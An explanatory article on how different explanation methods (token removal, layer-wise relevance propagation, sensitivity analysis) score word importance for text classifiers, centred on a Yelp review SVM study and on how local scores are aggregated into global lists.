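# Correlation between global token-importance scores from different explanation methods, and what low agreement means for trusting them

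## What is being compared, and the example used throughout

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as complaint or no complaint. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning, which adjusts the program to fit thousands of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules it sorts by, so the people who build or check the model need another way to find out which words drive its output. Explanation methods serve that purpose, and many of them can give each word in the vocabulary a number for how much it affects the model's output.

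Different explanation methods produce different lists of token-importance scores. A common way to compare two lists is to compute their correlation, which is 1 when they line up perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Gholizadeh and Zhou, 2021) does this for a classifier of Yelp reviews. The study is small enough to follow from start to finish, and it correlates scores both between different methods and between two samples of text for the same method.

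### Text classifiers and word vectors

Software splits a text into tokens before a classifier can use it. In the Yelp study, each token is a word. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) writes a text as a sequence $X = [w_1, \ldots, w_L]$ of $L$ tokens. The model $M$ outputs a number $M(X)[y]$ for each possible label $y$, and the predicted label is the one with the highest number. With only two labels, a single probability is enough, because a review with a 0.98 probability of being bad has a 0.02 probability of being good.

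Models compute with numbers, so each word must first be converted into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. Researchers construct embeddings so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors for "mediocre" and "lackluster" should be close together, which helps a classifier trained on examples containing only one of them to handle the other. Embeddings also make explanation harder, because a person wants one score for "mediocre", but the model receives 300 numbers for it, and some methods first score each number separately. A word missing from the embedding file, perhaps a misspelling or a word from another language, has no vector for the model to use.

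A model learns from labelled texts called training data. Developers hold back other texts, the evaluation data, to test the model on material it did not learn from. A model that does much better on its training data has overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of those texts. An explanation method can likewise score words on the training texts and again on the evaluation texts. If the two lists differ a great deal, the scores depend heavily on which texts were sampled.

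### Local and global scores

One two-star review in the Yelp data reads, in full, "Over priced and mediocre food". An explanation method gives each of these five words a local score, which is the importance of one occurrence of a word in one text. "Mediocre" also appears in a four-star review that praises the food and the people but calls the service mediocre. Its local score there can be different because the model's output also depends on the other words in the review.

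A global token-importance score is one number for each word, made by combining the word's local scores over many texts. The token-removal method deletes a word and records how the model's output changes. With this method, "mediocre" pushed reviews most strongly towards the bad label. Gholizadeh and Zhou scaled their lists so that the top word scores 1.00. On that scale, "outrageous" scored 0.28 with token removal and 0.77 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through a neural network and divides it among the input words.

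Combining local scores into global ones is harder for text than for a table. In a table of loan applications, the same column holds the income in every row, so a method can average that column's scores. The third position in a review might hold "and" or "disappointing", so the method has to average by word instead, which loses information. As Gholizadeh and Zhou point out, a word can affect a prediction by being absent, and the joint effect of a phrase is hard to separate from the effects of its words. For example, a single score for "bad" can't reflect that "not bad" is mild praise.

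Developers build such lists in different settings. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a classifier that flags possible HIV cases from patients' records. To score a word for one patient, the paper takes a weight from inside the model for each occurrence of the word, multiplies it by the weight the model gives to the surrounding chunk of text, and adds up the products. A further weighted step combines the patients' scores into one list for the whole group.

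A global list is a poor guide to any one text, however. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) reports that, for software that detects machine-written dialogue, phrases ranked over the whole dataset characterised each class well but often had little to do with the utterance being classified. Rankings made separately for each type of utterance were more relevant to single predictions. Some global explanations are not lists of scores. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for a small set of features that, once fixed, usually keeps the classifier's label the same whatever the other features are. Correlation can be used only when each method gives every word a score.

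### Who compares explanation methods, and why

Banks employ model validators, who check a model before and during its use and want to know whether it works for sensible reasons. Gholizadeh and Zhou describe several problems a text classifier can have that a list of important words can reveal. A chief executive's name may have become a strong predictor, though the connection could vanish when that person leaves. Wording from a standard disclaimer may stand in for something else. Some words may act as proxies for a customer's sex, race or age. A validator who finds the executive's name near the top of one method's list and far down another's has to decide whether there is a problem to fix.

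Gholizadeh and Zhou also recommend continuing to check which words matter in new text after the model is in use. If a bank uses a classifier to spot emerging trends in complaints, the classifier's past accuracy is only a partial guide to how it will do next. They ran the same analysis on complaints from the bank's own customers, but those data were confidential and they published only the Yelp version.

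Their motive was partly regulatory. They cite SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from US bank supervisors that required validation to include an evaluation of a model's "conceptual soundness". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that letter in April 2026. Its full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions "interpretability measures" as an option that may be more practical for some models than reviewing their theory. The guidance covers non-generative AI, which includes classifiers like the Yelp one, and sets no enforceable standards. Outside the United States, *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, treats explainability as essential for accountability and consumer trust, and calls the limited explainability of complex models a significant challenge for financial institutions and their regulators.

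Many firms already use several explanation methods. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of those using AI, 81% used some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which gives a general ranking of a model's inputs, and Shapley values (64%), which credit each input with its average contribution across combinations of inputs. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

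In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviews show that disagreement comes up in ordinary work, but they concerned local explanations, so they do not show how often global lists conflict.

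Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, tested whether explanation methods rank features correctly. They generated artificial tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features and chose how the outcome depended on the features, so they knew the true ranking. They then fitted four kinds of model and compared the rankings from four explanation methods with the true one, repeating this 500 times. When the features were independent of each other, the rank correlation with the true ranking was close to 1. When the features were correlated, typical values fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and a few runs gave negative values.

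Nobody has a true ranking of the words for a classifier trained on real reviews. A validator can still compare lists with one another, as Gholizadeh and Zhou did.

### The design of the Yelp study

The reviews came from a data set that Yelp released for a competition in 2013, with 229,907 reviews of businesses in Phoenix, Arizona. Each is rated from one to five stars. Gholizadeh and Zhou labelled reviews with one or two stars as bad and four or five stars as good, and left out the three-star reviews. They drew 10,000 reviews for training and 20,000 for evaluation, with equal numbers for each star rating. They deliberately kept the training set small because labelled text is expensive to obtain in many real projects, and because a small sample let them see whether overfitting would disturb the explanations.

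The model being explained is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest margin between two classes. Each review, whatever its length, is represented by 300 numbers, which are the average of ready-made vectors for its words from a collection called ConceptNet Numberbatch. Averaging discards word order, so two reviews made of the same words in a different order give the model identical inputs. One four-star review begins "Not bad Had better had worse", and the SVM gave it a probability of being bad that rounds to 1.0.

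The SVM does reasonably well. In the evaluation data it caught 8,538 of the 10,058 bad reviews, a recall of 85%. It also marked 1,703 good reviews as bad, so its precision, the share of reviews marked as bad that really were bad, is 83%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.84 on the evaluation data and 0.86 on the training data. The gap is small, so overfitting is at most mild.

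Token removal works on any classifier because it needs only the model's output before and after the deletion. Gholizadeh and Zhou applied it directly to the SVM. They call it a permutation-based approach, but it differs from standard permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across examples and measures how much the model's error rises.

The form of LRP they used needs a neural network with layers to pass the score back through, so they trained a surrogate model, a second model that imitates the SVM, and explained that instead. The surrogate is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along the text. These filters cover two, three or four neighbouring words at a time, so word order within short phrases can affect the CNN's output, but not the SVM's. The CNN started from the same word vectors but learned from the SVM's predictions instead of the real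 labels. The two models gave the same label to 9,287 of the 10,000 training reviews, and the CNN's F1 score against the SVM's predictions was 0.93.

The third method, sensitivity analysis, scores a word by how steeply the output changes when the numbers in the word's vector change slightly. Gholizadeh and Zhou also ran it on the CNN, using the same software package they used for LRP.

| Method | Model it was run on | What a local score measures |
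|---|---|---|
| Token removal | SVM | Change in the output when the word is deleted |
| LRP | CNN imitating the SVM | The word's share of the output |
| Sensitivity analysis | CNN imitating the SVM | Squared size of the output's gradient with respect to the word's vector |

They combined the local scores into global ones separately for the training and evaluation reviews, which gave six lists of scores from three methods. The SVM learned only from the 10,000 training reviews, but the CNN learned from both sets, so the evaluation reviews were new only to the SVM.

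### Two questions

We can use the six lists to check each method's repeatability, which is whether it gives similar scores when the text changes. In the Yelp study, the correlation between each method's training list and its evaluation list is between 0.90 and 0.96.

One can also ask whether different methods give similar scores, which is cross-method agreement. Here Gholizadeh and Zhou found correlations between 0.31 and 0.67.

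## How each method scores a word in one text

The three methods in the Yelp study define importance differently, so we should expect them to disagree somewhat. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output on a text $x$ for the class of interest, such as the score or probability for "bad review".

### Token removal

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, call token removal leave-one-out. The score of word $i$ is

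$$\text{removal}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that word. Suppose a review has a 0.90 probability of being bad, and the probability falls to 0.70 without the word "mediocre". The word then scores 0.20. A negative score means that the probability rose when the word was gone. Gholizadeh and Zhou also used the probability of the bad class as the output.

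Removal scores depend only on the model's outputs, so two programs that compute the same function always get the same scores, even if their internal workings differ. This property is called implementation invariance. Scoring a 200-word review takes 201 runs of the model, one on the full text and one with each word removed. This takes little computing time for an SVM that takes 300 numbers as input, but You and colleagues consider it prohibitively slow for modern deep networks.

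In a model that averages word vectors, we can delete a word by dropping it and averaging the rest, or by replacing its vector with zeros and still dividing by the original number of words. These options give different scores, as the worked example below shows.

A word's importance also depends on whether $f$ is a probability or the raw score behind it. Many classifiers compute a raw score $s$ and convert it to a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If deleting a word from one text lowers $s$ from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50. If deleting it from another text lowers $s$ from 6 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.993. The raw score drops by 1 in both texts, but the probability changes much less in the second because it was already close to 1, where the curve is nearly flat.

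### Permutation importance

Standard permutation importance, which is easy to confuse with the Yelp study's "permutation" method, compares the model's error on a table of labelled examples before and after one column is shuffled:

$$\text{importance}_j = E(\text{data with column } j \text{ shuffled}) - E(\text{original data})$$

Here $E$ measures error, such as the share of wrong predictions. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. The score measures a feature's role across the whole data set, so there is no permutation importance for one word in one review.

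Token removal does not need labels, but permutation importance does, because it counts errors and that requires knowing the right answers. Gholizadeh and Zhou point out that evaluation data often have no labels, and they designed their analysis to need only predicted ones.

The two scores can also differ for the same word. A classifier might learn to treat "Tuesday" as a sign of a bad review, though the word has nothing to do with quality. Deleting "Tuesday" would then change the output, so token removal would give it a sizeable score. Shuffling it across new reviews would hardly raise the error, because the word was not helping the model predict correctly. A model validator looking for unjustified influences would find this one with token removal but could easily miss it with permutation importance.

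Shuffling also requires one column per word, as in a table of word counts. Each of the Yelp SVM's 300 inputs instead mixes together all the words in the review, so shuffling one input would not show how important "mediocre" is.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP uses the unaltered text and a single forward pass through the model. Bach and colleagues introduced it for images in 2015. Arras, Horn and colleagues were the first to apply it to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016).

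A neural network consists of layers of units. Unit $j$ multiplies each of its $n$ inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the results, together with a constant $b_j$ called the bias. If we spread the bias evenly over the inputs, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} + b_j/n$ to the total. Now suppose that LRP has already worked out the unit's relevance $R_j$, its share of the final output. It passes this share down in proportion to the contributions:

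$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, a total of 4, the inputs receive 6, 4 and −2. An input usually feeds several units in the next layer, so its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them. The procedure starts at the output, where the class being examined has a relevance of $f(x)$ and every other class has zero, and repeats layer by layer until it reaches the word vectors.

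The rule breaks down when the contributions almost cancel. Two inputs that contribute 5 and −4.999 have a total of 0.001, so one receives 5,000 times the unit's relevance and the other −4,999 times. To prevent this, Arras and colleagues add a small stabiliser with the same sign as the total:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + s_j/n}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + s_j}\, R_j, \qquad s_j = \pm\varepsilon$$

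With their value of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two inputs receive 455 and −454 times the relevance, which is still large but far less extreme. A bigger $\varepsilon$ evens out the shares further, and in the limit every input gets the same amount. The value is a matter of choice, and Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used $10^{-7}$ on CNNs for Yelp reviews and several other kinds of text.

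In both versions of the rule, the shares add up to $R_j$. Nothing disappears between layers, so the scores at the bottom add up to the output at the top:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

The conservation property means that the words' scores add up exactly to the model's output. Whether it holds depends on how a method treats the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the bias out of the inputs' contributions, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance and the sum is no longer exact.

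*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) gives the full equations for a text CNN, and Gholizadeh and Zhou describe the same layer-by-layer method. We can use the review "Over priced and mediocre food" as an example.

A CNN filter that covers two words produces four values for this review, one for each pair of neighbouring words. A max-pooling layer keeps only the highest of the four. A dense layer, in which every input connects to every unit, then combines the highest values from all the filters into the class scores.

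LRP goes through these steps backwards. In the dense layer, it uses the proportional rule to give each filter a share of the class score. In the max-pooling layer, it gives all of a filter's relevance to the word pair with the highest value. If that pair is "mediocre food", the other three positions receive none. In the convolutional layer, it uses the proportional rule again to spread the relevance over that pair's 600 numbers, 300 for each word. Adding up the 300 portions for "mediocre" gives the word one signed score. Relevance passes unchanged through any function with one input and one output, such as the one that replaces negative values with zero.

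Winner-takes-all gives many words in a long review a score of exactly zero. The CNNs that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained had 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each filter picks one winning phrase, so at most 30 phrases in a review can get a nonzero score, and every word outside them scores zero. Deleting such a word can still change the output, because it brings the word's neighbours together and may create a new winning phrase.

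### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures slope. For a word whose vector has $D$ numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_D$, the score is

$$R = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

The slopes $\partial f/\partial x_d$ form the gradient with respect to the word's vector, so the score is the squared length of that gradient. A single backward pass through the network can compute these gradients for all the words.

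Squaring removes the sign, so a word that pushes towards "bad" gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards "good". Gholizadeh and Zhou note that adding up the slopes instead would keep a sign, but they consider the result inappropriate because the separate numbers in a word vector have no common direction. Arras and colleagues give an example from a newsgroup post about space sickness, which mentions a roller coaster ride. When they explained the score for a topic other than motorcycles, LRP gave "ride" a strongly negative score, while sensitivity analysis gave it a positive one.

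A steep slope also does not mean that a word contributed to the output. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis highlights patches of empty street, because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score, while LRP highlights the scooter. Gholizadeh and Zhou similarly object that a high sensitivity in text may be pure noise. They also warn that if an analyst estimates the slope by changing the input by a small step $h$ and measuring the difference in output, the result can depend heavily on $h$.

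### A three-word review worked by hand

A very small model can show how the methods diverge. Each word's vector is a single number, and the model averages these numbers and multiplies the average by a weight $w$. The Yelp SVM also averages word vectors, but each of its vectors has 300 numbers. With $w = 1$ and a review of $T = 3$ words whose values are 3, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so the model's output is $f = 1$.

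**LRP** scores each word by its contribution to the output, $we/T$, where $e$ is the word's value. The scores are 1, 1/3 and −1/3, which add up to the output of 1.

**Token removal.** Removing the first word leaves 1 and −1, which average 0, so the output falls by 1 and the word scores 1. Removing the second leaves the average of 3 and −1 at 1, so it scores 0. Removing the third raises the average to 2, so it scores −1. With $w = 1$, the general formula for the score is $(e - \bar{e})/(T-1)$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of $e$ over all $T$ words.

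**Sensitivity analysis.** The slope of the output with respect to any one word is $w/T = 1/3$, so every word scores 1/9.

| Word's value | LRP | Removal, averaging the remaining words | Removal, setting the word to zero | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| −1 | −1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/9 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

LRP assigns the middle word a third of the output, while token removal assigns it zero. Both scores are correct, because the word supplies a third of the sum, but removing it would leave the output unchanged, since its value equals the average of the other two.

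If removing a word means averaging the remaining ones, the removal scores in this model always add up to zero. A word gets a positive score only if it is more negative about the restaurant than the review's average word. In a review with the values 3, 2 and 1, every word counts towards "bad", and LRP gives them scores of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Removal gives them 1/2, 0 and −1/2. The mildest complaint gets a negative score because the review's average would be more negative about the restaurant without it.

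If we set the word to zero instead, removal and LRP agree exactly. This holds for linear models in general, as You and colleagues point out, and is one reason researchers have treated LRP as a substitute for removal that requires less computation. Samek and colleagues compare LRP with sensitivity analysis for a linear classifier. LRP scores each input as its value times its weight, while sensitivity analysis uses the squared weight and ignores the value.

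The sensitivity column is constant because the model uses only the average of the word vectors. In any such model, every word in a text affects the output through the same average, so every word has the same slope. If Gholizadeh and Zhou had run sensitivity analysis on their SVM, every word in a given review would have received the same score. The method can give words different scores only on a model that reads each word's vector separately, such as their CNN.

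All four columns come from correct calculations on the same model and text. They differ because a word's share of the output, the effect of deleting it and the local slope are different quantities. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that every method rests on assumptions, for instance about what the absence of a word means or which quantity the scores should add up to. When two explanations conflict, they write, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

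### Early comparisons of LRP and sensitivity analysis

Arras and colleagues tested which scores are better at picking out the words a model relies on, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts about twenty topics. They trained a CNN that assigned 80% of the test posts to the right topic, then removed up to 50 words from each of 4,963 longer posts by setting the words' vectors to zero.

The first experiment deleted words from the 4,154 posts that the CNN had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scored words. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP's ranking, more slowly with the ranking from sensitivity analysis, and slowest with random deletions. The second experiment deleted words from the 809 posts that the CNN had misclassified, starting with the words that scored lowest for the true topic. With LRP, accuracy rose, because the lowest scores belonged to words that counted against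 the true topic. With sensitivity analysis, the deletions had less effect than random ones.

The longer paper, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, repeated both experiments on three CNNs, with filters that covered one, two or three words. It added a third experiment, in which Arras and colleagues took wrongly classified posts and deleted the words that most supported the wrong topic. LRP performed best in all three experiments.

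These results are good evidence that LRP gave the more useful ranking on those networks, but the tests suited it. In a linear model, a word's LRP score matches the effect of deleting the word by zeroing its vector, which is how the researchers deleted words. The second experiment looked for words that count against a topic. A method with unsigned scores cannot find these, because it gives its lowest scores to words that hardly matter either way. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since three of the five had helped to invent LRP.

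The gap between LRP and sensitivity analysis was much smaller in another test in the longer paper. Arras and colleagues weighted each word vector in a post by the word's score, added the weighted vectors into one vector per post, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort the posts by topic from those vectors alone. For the CNN with two-word filters, the best accuracy was 80.8% with LRP and 79.9% with sensitivity analysis.

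### LRP for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and the rules for a text CNN do not cover everything in them. In a step called attention, a transformer updates each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. It computes the weights for each text by comparing pairs of tokens and applying the softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The proportional rule assumes fixed weights, but in attention both the weights and the vectors they multiply depend on the words, so it is unclear which should get the credit.

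Early work avoided the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, but not of individual words. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size, as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the vectors and not through the computation that produced the weights.

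AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through both. Where the model multiplies two quantities, each receives half. For the softmax step they approximate the function by a straight line at the current input, which gives

$$R_i = x_i \Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a raw score, $s_i$ is the resulting weight and $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above. This step does not conserve the total. Softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat that part of the output as a bias that absorbs relevance. In normalisation layers they pass relevance through unchanged, because a straight-line approximation at the current input would let the bias absorb nearly all of it.

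One test of relevance scores replaces tokens in film reviews, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. A good ranking produces a large gap between the two curves of the model's output. On the language model LLaMA 2-7B, the gap was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and about zero for random scores.

AttnLRP does not perform best on every task. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb, so the verb's subject should matter most. The table gives the share of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject. "LRP" here treats attention weights as constants, and "gradient size" is the better of two scores, one of which is sensitivity analysis.

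| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gradient size | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Gradient size matched AttnLRP on BERT but barely beat chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes so much between models with similar components. The early finding that LRP beats sensitivity analysis is therefore not enough to choose a method for a new model.

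The same paper shows how to compute these versions of LRP with standard software. In a simple linear model, multiplying each input by its slope, without squaring, gives LRP scores. With small changes to how the software computes slopes, the same multiplication gives LRP or AttnLRP scores for a whole transformer in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of the method on forecasting models.

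A transformer needs separate information about word order, which many models add to each token's vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting LRP* that ignoring the relevance that belongs to this information breaks conservation. They give position its own share of relevance and combine it with the word's share. Their final score adds up only the positive parts, so it cannot show that a word counted against the prediction.

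To avoid writing new rules for every type of model, Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that software combines into larger networks. These rules covered 99.92% of the computing steps in 15 different models without model-specific code.

LRP is a family of methods that use different combinations of rules. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that LRP gave the most faithful scores on three transformers that model gene activity. For each model, the researchers had used the same kind of test to pick the best combination of rules, which gives LRP an advantage over methods with no settings to adjust.

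AttnLRP divides relevance equally at each multiplication, so its scores also depend on how the programmer arranges the calculation. You et al. show this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the final step gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, so the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Their removal scores are equal under both orders, because setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the product by 24.

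You et al. then computed LRP and token-removal scores on BERT, correlated them within each text, and averaged the correlations over texts. On short film-review sentences, the average was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On full-length reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. The two methods' scores matched exactly in the three-word example, but they don't on BERT, even though both explain the same model.

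Despite LRP's low correlation with removal, both versions of it separated important from unimportant words better than the removal scores did when You and colleagues deleted many words in order of their scores. The advantage was slight on the short sentences and twofold on the full reviews. Redundancy is a likely reason. If "awful" appears five times in a review, deleting one occurrence changes little, so each gets a low removal score even though together they may decide the outcome.

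## From single occurrences to one score for each word

A review that uses "awful" five times gives that word five local scores, and a set of 10,000 reviews may give it hundreds. To reduce them to one number, an analyst has to choose which texts to include, how to pool scores within a word, whether to keep the scores' signs, whether to add or average, and how often a word must appear to be included. Each choice can change the ranking even when the model and the explanation method stay the same.

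### Which texts to include

Gholizadeh and Zhou used only reviews of the positive class, which in their study means bad reviews. This matters for words whose effect depends on context. A model that processes phrases may count "cheap" towards "bad" in "cheap plastic plates" and towards "good" in "cheap and delicious". A list built from bad reviews will mostly reflect the first use.

The analyst can pick out the bad reviews by their true labels or by the model's predictions, which differ when the model misclassifies a review. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) both use the model's predictions to build a list for each class. Mor and colleagues also keep only texts of up to 200 characters, because a single word has less influence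 on a longer text.

### Pooling within a word

Some methods score each of the $D$ numbers in a word's vector separately. If those scores are $u_1, \ldots, u_D$, two common ways to pool them are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} u_d, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} u_d^2}$$

The mean keeps the sign but lets opposite scores cancel, so scores of 5 and −5 have a mean of 0. Their $L_2$ norm is about 7.1, because the norm measures only size. LRP's plain sum ranks words in the same order as the mean, and sensitivity analysis uses the square of the gradient's $L_2$ norm.

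Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested how much this choice matters. Their models read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to similar inputs, so they scored the words of English examples and of their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, then computed the rank correlation between the scores of matching words. On a related English data set, they also measured how well the scores matched the words people had highlighted as important, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

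| Method | Translations, mean | Translations, $L_2$ | Human highlights, mean | Human highlights, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times slope | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Absolute slope | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Word vector alone | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. With input times slope, changing only the pooling raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.72. With absolute slopes, the correlation barely changed, because there are no negative values to cancel positive ones.

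The last row is a reason to be cautious about calling the $L_2$ scores more faithful. The method there uses the numbers in the word's vector as scores and ignores the model's prediction, yet it reaches 0.70. A method can therefore be consistent across translations without explaining any decision. Human highlights show what people find relevant, which may not be what the model uses. When Zaman and Belinkov removed the top-scored words instead, the choice of pooling made little difference. Their experiments also cover only one task and two types of model.

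They also compared explaining the score of the predicted class with explaining the loss, which measures the model's error against the correct label. This choice mattered much less than pooling. For input times slope with $L_2$, the correlation across translations was 0.72 either way. Using the loss usually gave an equal or slightly higher correlation, but for Integrated Gradients with $L_2$ it lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.56.

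Using the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the correct label's probability, $p$, can still affect a global list. The usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-1/p$ times the gradient of $p$. This factor is the same for every word in a correctly classified text, so the words keep the same order of gradient size, but it differs between texts, giving one with $p = 0.5$ about twice the weight of one with $p = 0.98$.

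Transformers often split a word into pieces and score each piece, so the scores must be combined into one for the word. Suppose the pieces of "lackluster" score 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) would add them to get 0.4, as would *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which notes that adding preserves the total of the scores. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) takes the mean, here 0.13, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, 0.5. Adding favours words with many pieces, which are often rare. The Yelp study avoided this problem because its tokens were whole words.

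Even whole words can have several partial scores. *DocXEval* (2026) examines models that process document pages, where a token's text and its position on the page get separate scores. With Integrated Gradients, some tokens had a strongly positive score for one and a strongly negative score for the other, so their totals were close to zero.

### Sums, averages and signs

Let $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ be the local scores of a word that occurs $n$ times. Three common ways to combine them are

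$$\text{sum} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k, \qquad \text{mean absolute value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |a_k|$$

Gholizadeh and Zhou used the average. In the invented example below, positive scores push towards "bad", and each rule puts a different word first.

| Word | Local scores | Sum | Average | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01, 300 times | **3.0** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
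| mouldy | 0.5, once | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| cheap | 0.8, 0.6, −0.6, −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.6** |

"The" has the highest sum only because it is common. "Mouldy" has the highest average, but that average comes from one review. "Cheap" changes the output most per occurrence, but its positive and negative scores largely cancel in the other two columns.

A word's score also depends on when the analyst removes the signs. Havaldar and colleagues take absolute values before combining occurrences. If they combined them by averaging, "cheap" would score 0.6. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) averages the signed scores first and ranks words by the absolute value of the average, which would give "cheap" only 0.1.

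Sums favour frequent words partly because local scores are noisy. Suppose a word has no real influence, but its scores are off by 0.02 on average, in either direction. Over 10,000 occurrences, their absolute values add up to 200. A word with a real score of 0.9 in each of 200 occurrences reaches only 180. Keeping the signs would help, since most of the noise would cancel. Averages favour rare words instead, because a word seen once keeps all the noise of its single score.

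Van der Linden and colleagues compared several rules using LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one text and uses its weights as scores. If $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in text $i$, then

$$I_j^{\text{root}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\text{number of texts with } W_{ij} \neq 0}$$

LIME's inventors proposed the first formula. Its square root compresses the scores but leaves their order unchanged, so the bias towards frequent words remains. The second formula is the mean absolute score over texts, excluding zeros. Excluding them would matter a great deal for LRP on a CNN, where many words score exactly zero. If a word scores 0.5 in two texts and zero in 18, its average is 0.5 without the zeros and 0.05 with them.

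Mor and colleagues worked with anchors instead of numerical scores. A word in a text is an anchor if the model very probably keeps its label when other words change at random but that word stays. For texts that the model assigned to class $c$, let $A^+$ be the number of times word $w$ is an anchor and $A^-$ the number of times it is not. The square root of the count and the average become

$$G_{\text{sq}}(w,c) = \sqrt{A^+(w,c)}, \qquad G_{\text{av}}(w,c) = \frac{A^+(w,c)}{A^+(w,c) + A^-(w,c)}$$

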